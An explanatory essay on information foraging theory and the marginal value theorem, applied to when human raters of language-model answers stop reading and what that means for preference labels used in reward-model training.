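# Information foraging theory and when readers stop reading a document

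## What information foraging theory is and what a rater of model answers does

Information foraging theory describes how people look for information, read it and decide when to stop. It treats them much as biologists treat an animal looking for food. Useful material lies in clumps, a clump yields less the longer the searcher works at it, and moving to another takes time. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed the theory in the 1990s for people searching large collections of documents, but it applies in principle to anyone who reads a text and is free to stop.

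A rater of model answers is such a reader. Raters judge what a language model has written, usually for pay, so that a developer can train models on their judgements. Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to a question, each 800 words long. She reads the opening of one, skims its headings and stops before the middle. She then reads the first third of the other answer, finds it clearer and clicks on it. The dataset records her click as a preference for the whole answer, though she has read fewer than 300 of its 800 words. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded raters doing this task and found that they often chose before they had finished reading, even though the answers averaged fewer than 150 words. Foraging theory bears on which parts of a longer answer a rater is likely to look at, and therefore on what a developer can learn from the rating.

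### From hummingbirds to documents

Information foraging theory grew out of optimal foraging theory in biology. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, dates the biological theory to 1966, when MacArthur and Pianka, and separately Emlen, published papers on which foods an animal should take. In the 1970s researchers also asked when an animal should leave a source of food, and Eric Charnov gave that question its classic mathematical treatment, worked out in 1973 and published in 1976. Pyke uses the example of a hummingbird, which gets nectar more slowly as a flower empties. Flying to another flower takes time and energy, so the bird has to stay for a while but not too long.

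Biologists working in this tradition first name the decision they want to explain. They then choose a "currency", a measurable stand-in for reproductive success, usually the animal's net rate of energy intake. They calculate which behaviour would maximise the currency and compare it with what the animal does. The method assumes that natural selection has brought foragers close to the best available behaviour. Pyke concludes that, after fifty years, the method has done well at predicting the direction of an effect but less well at predicting its size.

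Anthropologists used the same models for human hunters and gatherers. In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995), who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, took the models from both fields and applied them to people at computers. They argued that collecting information was becoming easy and the hard problem was making good use of the searcher's time. They compared querying a database to a wolf hunting prey, and setting up a filter for incoming news to a spider building a web and waiting. Hunters band together where a lone hunter risks days without food, and Pirolli and Card had seen market analysts cooperate in a similar way, passing references to one another so that nobody missed an important document.

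Pirolli and Card (1999) gave a fuller statement of the theory four years later in *Information foraging*, published in *Psychological Review*. Their central assumption is that people will, when they can, change their strategies or their surroundings to gain valuable information at the highest possible rate. "Rate" means value divided by time. Time is fairly easy to measure and also serves as a rough measure of mental effort. Value is harder to measure because, unlike the calories in food, a document's value depends on the reader's task. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, repeats an example of Pirolli's in which the value can be calculated. A shopper sees a product at price $X$, then uses a comparison site to find it elsewhere at price $Y$. If the search cost her $C$, the information was worth $X - Y - C$. Bryant points out that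 most reading has no such price attached.

In 1995 Pirolli and Card said explicitly that they did not assume people have perfect information or unlimited powers of calculation, and they granted that people often settle for what is good enough. The optimum is a benchmark for what a well-adapted forager could achieve, and a gap between it and observed behaviour needs explaining. The reader may have misjudged what lay ahead, or the analyst may have left out some of the time or effort involved.

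An analyst who may redefine value after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the benchmark is useful only if someone fixes the measure of value in advance. Pirolli and Card did this in their experiments through the instructions, which defined value as the number of relevant documents a participant collected. A rater's work has no equally obvious unit of value. She needs a passage to help her choose between two answers, so a paragraph full of facts that a user would want may have very little value to her once she has made up her mind.

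Pirolli has also made a stronger claim, summarised by Bryant, that the mental mechanisms people use to look for information originally evolved for finding food. The models don't depend on this claim, since people could equally well learn from practice which sources are worth their time.

### Patches, scent and diet

A patch is a bounded source of information that a reader can stay in or leave. The patch model concerns how long to stay. Its main result, Charnov's marginal value theorem, is that the best time to leave is when the patch's yield has dropped to the average for the whole environment. The analyst chooses what counts as a patch, since a library, a document in the library and a paragraph in the document all have boundaries that a reader can cross. For the rater above, each answer is a patch, and switching takes a glance across the screen. Pirolli and Card suspected that information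 normally has diminishing returns, partly because relevant documents repeat one another. The paragraphs of a long answer can also repeat one another.

Readers also need some idea of what a patch holds before they spend time on it. Information scent is the value that a reader expects from unread material, judging by cues such as headings, links or opening words. Pirolli and Card studied Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorted a huge collection into clusters of similar documents and displayed a few typical words and titles for each. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, noted that four lines of text commonly had to represent 100,000 documents. Users chose where to go based on those lines. In a model's answer, the section headings and the first words of each paragraph serve as similar cues. They can mislead, and a reader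 can correct a wrong expectation only by reading the text.

Diet models deal with the kinds of item worth taking up at all. Suppose that a forager can sort items into types, and that for each type $i$ she knows three averages: $\lambda_i$, the number of such items she meets per minute of searching; $g_i$, the value she gets from one; and $t_i$, the minutes it takes to deal with one. Her diet $D$ is the set of types she accepts. Each minute of searching then brings her $\lambda_i g_i$ in value from type $i$ and costs her a further $\lambda_i t_i$ minutes of handling. Her overall rate of gain is

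$$R_D = \frac{\sum_{i \in D} \lambda_i g_i}{1 + \sum_{i \in D} \lambda_i t_i}$$

where the 1 in the denominator is the minute of searching itself. To find the best diet she ranks the types by profitability, $g_i / t_i$, and works down the list. She adds a type only if its profitability is at least as high as the rate she already gets from everything ranked above it. Any type below that line would drag the average down, because while she handles a poor item she cannot be finding a good one.

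Suppose a researcher finds one solid report for every 20 minutes of searching. Each report takes 10 minutes to read and gives her 30 units of value, so its profitability is 3 units per minute. If she reads only reports, her overall rate is $30 / (20 + 10) = 1$ unit per minute. She also comes across forum threads, which each give 4 units for 5 minutes of reading, a profitability of 0.8. She should ignore them because 0.8 is below her overall rate. If she meets a thread every 5 minutes of searching and reads each one, her rate falls to 0.92, and if she meets one every minute, it falls to about 0.85. But if she finds only one report for every 50 minutes of searching, reports alone yield 0.5 units per minute. That is below the threads' profitability of 0.8, so the threads are now worth reading.

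Whether a type of item belongs in the diet depends on how common the more profitable types are, not on how common it is itself. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which someone with better things to read should throw away whether one piece arrives or fifty. The rule also has the forager take either every item of a given type that it encounters or none of them.

There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. Pirolli reports that users of Scatter/Gather opened more clusters when the topic was easier, meaning that experts had found more relevant documents on it (an average of 865 for easy topics and 56 for hard ones). Presumably more clusters were then worth the time. A simple diet model predicted the right ordering, and its predicted number of clusters was within about 25% of the number users selected. This is encouraging, but the fit is loose, and Pirolli himself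 called the model coarse and summarized the result without giving the underlying data.

For a rater, the diet rule would apply to kinds of content inside an answer. If checking a citation takes three minutes and seldom changes which answer she prefers, then under the rule she ignores citations, however many the answer contains. This is a deduction from the model, and the Scatter/Gather result does not test it.

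Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, doubt that foraging is still the right picture now that people can have a language model produce what they want. In their view, someone who prompts a model, trims its output and prompts again is growing information, and her effort goes into shaping the text instead of travelling between sources. They may well be right about users, but a rater who receives a ready-made prompt and two finished answers is still foraging, because she has two patches in front of her and limited time.

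### How a choice becomes a training signal

Preference annotation is the task of reading a prompt and two answers and choosing the better one. De Langis and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other recommends mayonnaise and mustard, then claims that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater in the example preferred the mayonnaise answer. Ordinary annotation would record only her choice, perhaps with a brief reason, so nobody could tell whether she found the remark about weapons amusing, disliked it or didn't notice it.

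Some raters score a single answer instead of comparing two, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) includes recordings of raters reading under both methods. Large developers still have raters compare pairs of answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, mentions workers the company engages through outside platforms for "preference selection".

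Developers use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, $r$. In the common form of the method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred by a rater, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

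The input to $r$ is the whole answer. If the rater stopped after the first third of A and preferred it, the adjustment still raises the score of the complete text, including any false statement in its last paragraph. The label does not record where she stopped. One such label hardly matters, and if raters stopped at random places, then over many thousands of comparisons some raters would tend to read the parts that others skipped. But if they mostly stop early, the ends of long answers go largely unjudged, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help much. There may also be no second rater to catch the omission. In the dataset from which de Langis and colleagues drew their examples, one person had judged each pair.

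### Leaving, skipping and judging

"She stopped reading" can describe several different events. The patch model is about one of them, leaving, which means turning away from a document at least for the time being. The rater in the opening example turned away from the left-hand answer before its middle, and she could have gone back to it before she clicked.

A reader who skips part of a document is still reading it. For example, a rater might read the first paragraph of an answer, jump over a block of code and then read the conclusion. Whether she skips the code depends more on scent and diet than on the time she has already spent. Skipping is easy to confuse with leaving because a common measure, word coverage (the share of words in a text on which a reader measurably dwelt), doesn't distinguish them. A coverage of 60% on an 800-word answer could mean that she read the first 480 words and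 then left, or that she dwelt on three words in five from beginning to end. If she left, she would not have seen an error in the final paragraph, but if she continued to the end, she may well have noticed it.

Judging ends the task, and it is a different kind of decision from whether to keep reading an answer. Barack, in *What Is Foraging?*, defines foraging as a search that proceeds one option at a time, where the forager accepts or rejects the current option without deciding anything about the others. Staying with an answer or leaving it fits that definition, but preferring one of two answers doesn't, because choosing one means rejecting the other. Foraging theory may therefore predict when a rater leaves an answer without predicting which answer she will prefer or how sure she must be before she clicks.

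If one answer is plainly based on a misreading of the question, the rest of it is unlikely to change the rater's choice, and de Langis and colleagues accept that a rater may reasonably decide after seeing a small part of the text. A rater can also read both answers in full and still choose based on the impression the first lines made.

Researchers seldom have data on all three of when a reader left a page, what she skipped and how she judged it. A browser's log shows when she left but not which lines she read. Recordings of gaze or mouse movement can show what she skipped, but not what she thought of the parts she read. An ordinary preference dataset contains only the judgement.

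## The marginal value theorem applied to a document

A reader who leaves a document gives up the rest of it for the start of another. Charnov's marginal value theorem, originally about predators, identifies when that exchange becomes worthwhile. It applies to a reader who has many documents ahead of her, can stop reading any of them at any time, and loses a little time moving to the next.

### The derivation for one kind of document

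Suppose that all the documents are alike. The gain function $g(t)$ is the total value the reader has obtained from a document after $t$ seconds in it, and the switching cost $T$ is the number of seconds she needs to get to the next one. Each document then takes up $T + t$ seconds and brings in $g(t)$, so over a long run her rate of gain is

$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T + t}$$

The only thing she can choose is $t$. Differentiating $R$ gives

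$$R'(t) = \frac{g'(t) - R(t)}{T + t}$$

The term $g'(t)$ is the marginal rate, the value she gains per further second in the document. While the marginal rate is above $R$, another second of reading raises her long-run average, much as an exam mark above a student's average raises it. Once the marginal rate is below $R$, another second drags the average down. If returns diminish, the marginal rate starts high and falls, so the best moment to leave, $t^*$, comes when the two are equal:

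$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{T + t^*}$$

This is the theorem for a single type of patch. The right-hand side is her average over everything she does, including the time she spends switching.

One can also find $t^*$ graphically, by plotting $g$ against time and drawing a tangent to the curve from the point $T$ seconds to the left of the origin. The tangent touches the curve at $t^*$, and its slope is the best rate the reader can achieve. Pirolli and Card used this drawing to work out whether a change to an interface would lengthen or shorten reading times. They noted that predicting by how much would require much better information about the gain function.

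### An illustration with numbers

Take an invented document with the gain function

$$g(t) = G\left(1 - e^{-t/60}\right)$$

where $t$ is in seconds and $G$ is the value of everything in the document. The reader gets 63% of $G$ in the first minute, 86% by the end of the second and 95% by the end of the third. Putting this function into Charnov's condition and rearranging leaves an equation in the two times alone:

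$$e^{t^*/60} = 1 + \frac{t^* + T}{60}$$

It has to be solved numerically. For three switching costs the answers are:

| Switching cost | Best time to leave | Share of the document's value obtained | Long-run rate of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 23 seconds | 32% | 0.68 $G$ per minute |
| 15 seconds | 38 seconds | 47% | 0.53 $G$ per minute |
| 60 seconds | 69 seconds | 68% | 0.32 $G$ per minute |

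The exact figures depend on an arbitrary choice of curve and are not estimates of how long anyone reads, but the pattern is more general. When readers can switch documents faster, they should spend less time on each one, though the reduction is less than proportional. The switching times in the table differ by a factor of twelve, while the reading times differ by a factor of three. Leaving before the end can also be the best choice. If switching takes 5 seconds, the reader should leave two thirds of a document's value behind, and she gains value twice as fast as someone who needs a minute for every switch. Abandoning a document after 23 seconds therefore doesn't by itself show that she was careless or that the document was bad.

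The reader loses little by leaving somewhat too early or too late, so she has little reason to hit the best time exactly. If switching takes 15 seconds, she should leave after 38 seconds. If she leaves after only 20, she still gains at 92% of the best rate, and if she stays for a full minute, at 95%. If she stays for three minutes, long enough to collect nearly everything, her rate falls to 55% of the best.

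This may be part of why the theory's record on animals is so uneven. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reviewed two decades of work on the patch and diet models and reported that he and John Krebs had found only 11 clear quantitative fits among 125 studies, although about 64% of those studies had not set out to test quantitative predictions. The prediction that animals stay longer in a depleting patch when the next one is further away did far better. It held practically everywhere it had been tested, and Stephens knew of only two results that disagreed. He cautioned that this isn't specific evidence for Charnov's exact condition, because any model in which foragers maximise a rate would predict the same trend.

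### Documents of different kinds

Real documents differ, and a reader may sort them into types. Let $\lambda_i$ be the number of documents of type $i$ that she meets per second of switching time, and let $g_i(t_i)$ be what she gets from one of them in $t_i$ seconds. Her overall rate has the same form as in the diet model, except that she now chooses how long to spend on each item:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(t_i)}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i t_i}$$

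If she differentiates with respect to each $t_i$ in turn and sets the result to zero, the $\lambda_i$ in front cancels and the same condition remains for every type:

$$g_i'(t_i^*) = R^*$$

Here $R^*$ is the highest overall rate she can achieve. She should therefore leave documents of every type at the same marginal rate, which means staying longer in the richer ones. If a document's marginal rate is always below $R^*$, she should skip it.

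How long the reader should stay in the invented document depends strongly on the alternatives. If switching still takes 15 seconds but alternate documents are worth $2G$ instead of $G$, with the same 60-second curve, she should spend about 51 seconds on each rich document. Her stay in an ordinary document falls from 38 seconds to 9, and she takes only 14% of its value, although the ordinary document itself hasn't changed.

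Richer alternatives shorten reading only if they are richer than the document in hand. If every document doubled in value, $G$ would cancel out of the condition and she would still leave after 38 seconds. So the theorem does not predict that people will read less just because all texts have improved equally.

A forager can also change the environment, which Pirolli and Card called enrichment. As Bryant summarises their account, enrichment between patches reduces the time it takes to get from one to another. Saving links to frequently used sites does this. Enrichment within patches raises the return on time spent inside one, for instance when a searcher adds keywords to get a larger share of relevant results. In the cases Pirolli and Card drew, both kinds raise the overall rate of gain and shorten the optimal time to spend in a patch.

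In their 1995 paper, Pirolli and Card worked through a case of enrichment within patches using Scatter/Gather, a document browser. Relevant and irrelevant titles appeared in random order within a cluster, so a user scanning the list found relevant ones at a steady rate. Her gain function was therefore a straight line, which meant that if a cluster was worth starting, she should read it to the end. They then considered what would happen if the browser listed the titles most likely to be relevant first, which it could not do at the time. The gain function would rise quickly and then flatten, so the user would do better to leave before the end of the list. Improving the order further would raise the rate of gain and shorten the optimal stay.

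A writer enriches a document in a similar way by putting the main point first. Suppose the invented document keeps its total value but delivers it twice as fast, so that the 60 in the exponent becomes 30. With a 15-second switching cost, the reader now leaves after 26 seconds instead of 38 and takes away 58% of the value instead of 47%. She is better off, but she has seen less of the document. If model answers increasingly open with their conclusions, their readers would likewise have reason to leave earlier. This is a deduction from the theorem, and it depends on the reader wanting what the opening supplies.

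### Rules for a reader who cannot see the gain function

Charnov's condition describes the best moment to leave but is not a procedure anyone could follow, a distinction Stephens stresses. The model's forager already knows the gain function of every type of patch, recognises the type on arrival and learns nothing from what it finds there. A real reader finds useful points one at a time. Between two of them her rate of gain is zero, and she can't tell whether the rest of the document contains nothing more of use or the next sentence holds what she needs.

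A reader may also leave because what she has read shows that the document was poor from the start, a reason the original theorem leaves out. Stephens credits Oaten (1977) with the point that a forager can learn this about a patch from its experience there. Two readers may therefore stop at the same second, one because she has used up the good material and the other because she has found that there was none.

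Biologists have proposed several simple rules that rely only on what the forager can observe:

- Fixed time: leave after a set number of seconds in the patch.
- Fixed number: leave after a set number of finds.
- Giving-up time: leave when a set time has passed since the last find.
- Rate: leave when the recent rate of finding drops to a critical value.

Reading researchers call the rate rule satisficing when it is applied to text. The best rule for leaving a patch depends on how evenly the useful items are spread across patches. In *Patch leaving in humans*, Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008) illustrate the problem with someone collecting slugs from a forest floor. Finding a slug in a hollow suggests that the hollow is a good one, but it also leaves one fewer slug there, so the collector has to decide whether to stay or move on.

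If every patch holds about the same number of items, a forager learns nothing about a patch's quality from finding one. Each find only leaves fewer items, so it should make the forager more ready to leave. In the extreme case, where every patch holds exactly the same number, the best rule is to leave after a fixed number of finds. For example, a reader might be going through product sheets that each list the same five specifications she needs. She should leave each sheet once she has all five, or sooner if the last ones take too long to find.

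At the other extreme, most patches hold little and a few hold a lot. Old forum threads may be like this. A find is good evidence of more to come, so each one should extend the stay. Hutchinson and colleagues compare the mechanism to a clockwork egg timer. The forager winds it on arrival, gives it another turn with each find, and leaves when it rings. A giving-up time works similarly, because each find postpones departure.

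A random scatter, in which the number of items per patch follows a Poisson distribution, falls between these cases. Each find suggests that the patch started with more items but also leaves one fewer to find. These effects cancel exactly, so the forager should leave after a fixed time regardless of what she has found.

Hutchinson and colleagues simulated these rules in a fishing game. Each pond held 9.7 fish on average, a fish was more likely to surface when more remained, and moving to a new pond usually took 25 seconds. They calculated the optimal policy for each distribution of fish, then measured how close the simple rules came to it. The best giving-up time, between 31 and 40 seconds depending on the environment, achieved 88% of the optimal rate when the ponds were nearly equal and 97% when fish were concentrated in a minority of ponds. Leaving each pond after a fixed time matched the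 optimal rate when fish were scattered randomly and achieved 89% to 95% of it in the other environments.

They also tested what happened when a forager used a rule suited to a different environment. The policy that was best for nearly equal ponds achieved only 41% of the possible rate when the fish were concentrated, presumably because a forager waiting for her usual number in a poor pond may wait a very long time. A giving-up time tuned to the nearly equal ponds achieved 97% after the same change. When only the travel time changed, the optimal policy carried over slightly better than the giving-up time. But a reader rarely knows how the useful material is spread across the texts she is about to see, and the giving-up time protects her from the worst mistake in these simulations. People who played the game tended to leave too late.

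Animals may combine rules for when to leave a patch. Stephens describes an experiment by Kamil, Yoerg and Clements in which blue jays could feed from a patch that always held three, six or nine items, depending on the treatment. The birds had up to two months to learn the number. Leaving after that number of items would have been ideal, but the jays seemed to combine counting with giving up after a run of unsuccessful searches. The experimenters argued that this was safer, because a bird that only counted would miss the extra food if the patch ever held more than usual.

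A more demanding method is to estimate what remains and update the estimate with every find and every second that passes without one. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, worked out this Bayesian approach for a range of environments. Their simplest case has two kinds of patch that don't run down. Good patches yield finds at rate $\lambda_H$ and poor ones at the lower rate $\lambda_L$, and the two occur with probabilities $p_H$ and $p_L$. After $t$ seconds and $K$ finds, the logarithm of the odds that the patch is good is

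$$y(t) = K \ln\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_L} - (\lambda_H - \lambda_L)\,t + \ln\frac{p_H}{p_L}$$

The forager leaves when $y$ falls to a threshold. Suppose that good documents contain a useful point for every 10 seconds of reading, poor ones contain one for every 30 seconds, and the two are equally common. If a reader finds no useful points in the first 30 seconds, the chance that the document is good drops from 50% to 12%. If she finds one in that time, the chance is 29%, and if she finds three, it is 79%. Each useful point raises the odds that the document is good by enough to offset about 16 seconds of reading without finding one.

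When patches do run down, a find also lowers the expected yield, which makes the calculation harder. Kilpatrick and colleagues found that the best policy still agrees with Charnov's condition across a wide range of settings. But even an ideal forager, if it is very unsure how much a patch contains, will tend to stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early. So a reader who lingers over a weak document and abandons a strong one may be reasoning well but have too little evidence to tell them apart.

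A reader may also keep reading to learn about the source. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* extends Charnov's approach to cases where knowledge about the environment has value beyond the immediate reward. For example, a reader might finish a dull page on an unfamiliar website because it helps her judge whether to open the site's other pages.

### How well a text fits the assumptions

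Charnov's condition is easiest to apply when each second of reading adds a little less value than the one before. Stephens gives a weaker requirement, that the gain function rises at first and eventually bends downwards. For many texts, that bend comes late. A mathematical proof may have little value until its last step, and a long answer about a software bug may describe the background before giving the fix.

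Suppose that a document yields nothing for 40 seconds and then its whole value $G$ at once, in an environment where the reader otherwise gains 0.53 $G$ per minute. She would gain only about 0.35 $G$ by reading elsewhere for those 40 seconds, so she should stay. But if she leaves whenever her current rate falls below the average, she leaves immediately, because her rate starts at zero. To do well, she has to anticipate what the whole stretch will yield, and the text may give her few clues.

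Gains from food also add up in a way that gains from information don't. A bird that has eaten a berry keeps the calories whatever it finds next. A reader might learn from the first paragraph of an answer that two medicines are safe to take together, then from the last that they are not safe for people with kidney disease. If she has kidney disease and stops after the first paragraph, she is worse off than if she had read nothing. No ordinary gain function represents this well, since the value of the first paragraph depends on the last. Bryant notes that for intelligence analysts, evidence that could disprove a hypothesis is the most valuable kind because it speeds up the elimination of competing explanations. Such evidence can appear anywhere in a document, and a reader may not have seen it by the time new facts become scarce.

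Foragers may also not be trying to maximise a long-run rate. Stephens points to the many experiments in which animals choose a small reward soon over a larger one later, even when waiting would bring them more food over the whole session. The best explanation he knew of was that foragers expect interruptions, but he thought the preference was too strong and persistent for this to explain it fully. If readers have a similar preference, they will leave texts with late rewards even earlier than the theorem prescribes. This is a conjecture, since Stephens's evidence concerns animals.

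Finally, the theorem assumes a continuing supply of fresh patches. A person comparing two texts has only two, and she can return to either. Kilpatrick and colleagues considered foragers who return to patches they have partly used up. If the aim is to clear the whole environment as quickly as possible, the best policy is to try to finish each patch before leaving it, since every return trip takes time. Someone who had to read both texts completely should therefore finish one before starting the other. This result doesn't cover how little of each text she could read, which depends on what she needs them for.

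### A rater who has one decision to make

Pirolli and Card observed that people usually gather information for some other task, and that its value may lie in how much it improves the outcome of that task. A rater's task is to choose one of two answers, so a passage is useful to her only if it might change her choice from the wrong answer to the right one. The right answer here is the one she would choose after reading everything carefully.

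Suppose she has read part of both answers and would now choose A. Let $p$ be the chance that reading the rest would correct a wrong choice, less the chance that it would talk her out of a right one. Let $v$ be her own stake in being right, in money or its equivalent, and let $c$ be what a second of her time is worth to her. Reading on for another $s$ seconds pays her only if

$$p \times v > c \times s$$

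These numbers are again illustrative. If her time is worth 12 dollars an hour, 60 more seconds cost her 20 cents. Reading on is then worthwhile only if her stake exceeds 2 dollars at $p = 0.10$, or 10 dollars at $p = 0.02$. For comparison, a rater at the same hourly wage who spends five minutes on each pair of answers receives 1 dollar per pair.

A value of 0.10 for $p$ is not obviously low. Her present choice has to be wrong, the unread text has to contain evidence of the mistake, and she has to notice it and change her mind. If the chances are one in four, one in two and four in five, multiplying them gives a $p$ of 0.10. It would be much lower for a rater who is already fairly sure or who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error.

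Her stake may be low as well. It includes the satisfaction of doing the job properly, which is worth a lot to some people, and whatever she would lose if someone caught the mistake. Suppose only the possible loss matters to her, the developer checks one comparison in twenty, and a mistake that is caught costs her 10 dollars in future work. Her stake is then 50 cents, and another minute of reading is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.40. A correct label may be worth far more to the developer. If it is worth 5 dollars, then at $p = 0.10$ the extra minute brings the developer an expected 50 cents, but it brings the rater only 5 cents and costs her 20.

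The cost of her time depends on how she is paid. If she is paid per comparison, extra time on this pair takes time from the next, and $c$ is the average rate from Charnov's theorem, with the whole comparison as the patch and her pay as the gain. If she is paid by the hour with no quota, she loses no income by reading for another minute, though it still takes effort and may bore her. She should therefore read further. Raters whose work is checked more often should also read further, because more frequent checks raise $v$.

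The decision version can also imply a very different stopping point from the theorem's. When one answer has clearly misread the question, $p$ is close to zero and the rater can stop at once, even if the text is still supplying new facts quickly. In a close comparison, the last paragraph may be the only one that matters, and she should be willing to read through a lot of repetition to reach it. It would be a mistake for her to consider only whether the next sentence is worth the few seconds it takes, because the rest of the text may be worth reading even if no single sentence is worth reading on its own.

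All of this depends on her estimate of $p$, which she has to form before reading the text. Presumably she bases it on how often the later part of an answer changed her mind in past comparisons. If she usually stops early, she has little such experience, and in an ordinary preference task she doesn't learn afterwards what she missed. She could go on believing that late errors are rare until someone who has read to the end corrects her.

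## Laboratory tests of when people leave a depleting source

The marginal value theorem is hard to test on readers because nobody can see how much value a person gets from a page from second to second. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by paying people for countable items, such as fish or gems, and controlling how fast the supply runs down. They can then compare the best time to leave with the time people choose. People in these experiments respond to falling returns, but most stay too long.

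### Fish and words

Hutchinson and colleagues had 100 people play the fishing game used in their simulations. Each person played for 45 minutes and earned 20 euro cents per fish. A pond yielded a fish about every 20 seconds when it held ten and about every 40 seconds when it held five. In the instructions, the researchers warned players against both staying too long and leaving too soon.

Each player saw only one of four environments, with 25 players in each. After the first 15 minutes, which the researchers set aside for learning, the average visits compared with the best policy as follows:

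| Environment | Best average stay | Observed average stay | Share of the best possible rate achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal ponds, 25-second journey | 100 seconds | 168 seconds | 84% |
| Fish scattered at random, 25-second journey | 103 seconds | 183 seconds | 86% |
| Fish concentrated in some ponds, 25-second journey | 65 seconds | 207 seconds | 73% |
| Fish concentrated in some ponds, 15-second journey | 47 seconds | 170 seconds | 72% |

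Of the 100 players, 96 stayed longer on average than they would have under the best policy. Players with the shorter journey left sooner, as the theorem predicts, but individuals varied so much that the difference could have been due to chance.

People decided when to leave mostly by how long they had waited. They were more likely to leave the longer it had been since their last catch, and also if they had waited a long time for that catch. Once the researchers allowed for these waits, the number of fish caught made no detectable difference, even though the game displayed it on the screen. Each catch was associated with a stay about 19 seconds longer, and this hardly varied between environments. An increase of that size was about right where fish were concentrated in some ponds, but where the ponds were nearly equal, each catch should have led people to leave sooner.

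*Fishing for the Right Words* (Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) repeated the test with a task that required more thought. Sixty German speakers made words out of nine-letter sequences, earned 20 cents per word, and waited 25 seconds whenever they asked for a new sequence. Words became harder to find as a sequence ran out. Half the players received sequences of medium difficulty, and the other half a mixture of easy and hard ones.

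Here too, players were more likely to leave the longer they went without finding a word. A player who had gone 30 seconds without finding one was about 2.5 times as likely to leave in the next moment as one who had gone 5 seconds. She was a further 1.25 times as likely to leave if the wait before her last word had been 30 seconds instead of 5. But players did not follow a strict giving-up time. In about half of the sequences, a typical player had already waited longer for a word than she waited before leaving.

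Each word found delayed departure by about 13 seconds, with no significant difference between the groups, although theory predicted a longer delay for the players with mixed sequences. A more detailed analysis found one small difference in the predicted direction: finding more words in total made players slightly less ready to leave, but only in the mixed group. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, reach a more favourable view of people's ability to adjust, so people may be insensitive to the spread of patch quality only in some tasks.

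The players in the word game also stayed too long. Because the best time to leave depended on each person's vocabulary, Wilke and colleagues calculated how players would have done if they had left every sequence earlier. Leaving after 70% of the time they spent would have raised the overall rate of finding words by about 10%, and 50 of the 60 players would have found words at a higher rate.

One result is closer to reading because players learned to judge a source partly by its appearance, as readers do with headings. Sequences made of common letters contained more words, and players gradually began to use this as a cue. Given equal success on both, they were only 1.07 times as likely to leave a sequence with rare letters as one with common letters after 20 minutes, but 2.6 times as likely after 50 minutes.

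### Learning what time is worth

To apply the theorem, a forager needs to know the average rate of gain in her environment. Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, studied how people learn this rate. Players picked apples from a tree that yielded fewer with each harvest, and could leave for a fresh tree, which took time to reach. In two experiments, the researchers changed the environment between blocks of play, and the players adjusted their leaving times.

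A later study of dopamine, *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*, used the same game with journeys of 6 or 12 seconds between trees, whose yield fell to 88% or 94% of its previous value at each harvest. Suppose a fresh tree gives 10 apples, each harvest takes 3 seconds and the yield falls to 88% each time. With a 6-second journey, a player gets the most apples per second, 1.87, by harvesting each tree five times. With a 12-second journey, she should harvest each tree seven times.

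She can get close to this without any such calculation by keeping a running estimate, $\rho$, of her average rate. If harvest $i$ brings $r_i$ apples and takes $\tau_i$ seconds, including any travel, the learning rule used in this research updates the estimate as follows:

$$\rho_{i+1} = \rho_i + \left[1 - (1-\alpha)^{\tau_i}\right]\left(\frac{r_i}{\tau_i} - \rho_i\right)$$

The estimate moves towards the latest rate of return. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it moves, and the exponent gives more weight to experiences that took longer. The player then compares what she expects from the next harvest with what she would collect on average in the same time. If her estimate is 1.87 apples per second, she would collect 5.6 apples on average in the 3 seconds a harvest takes. Her fifth harvest brought 6.0 apples, so she expects 5.3 from a sixth, and she leaves because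 that is less than 5.6.

A single average is a good guide if the next patch is a random draw, but foragers often know something about the particular alternatives. Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021), in *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, gave people a few sites that replenished at different speeds. When people could choose which site to visit next, they left while returns were still higher, and earned more, than when they could not choose. Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026), in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, used three islands of treasure, 10 seconds apart by voyage, whose starting values drifted up and down over the 30 minutes of play. They recruited 150 people and analysed data from 127, who left an island sooner when they had reason to expect a lot from the other two, and later when they expected little. A rater's position is closer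 to this than to the apple game, because her alternative is one particular answer, which she may already have glanced at.

### Why people stay too long

Biologists call staying at a source past the best moment to leave overharvesting, and have found it in most of the animals they have tested. But *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* reports that the humans overharvested and the gerbils did not. The people had been told beforehand that trying to find every reward would hurt their results, and nothing in their training or their answers afterwards suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

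Overstaying is difficult to explain because quite different causes can produce the same behaviour. In the apple example, the best number of harvests is five. A player who discounts the value of moving on by 20%, perhaps because the fresh apples come later, will harvest seven times. Seven harvests also suit a player best if her satisfaction with a harvest grows with the square root of its size, which makes a fresh tree's large harvests less appealing. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from the number of harvests alone. Players also get little feedback that would correct the mistake, since seven harvests still bring in apples at 97% of the best rate.

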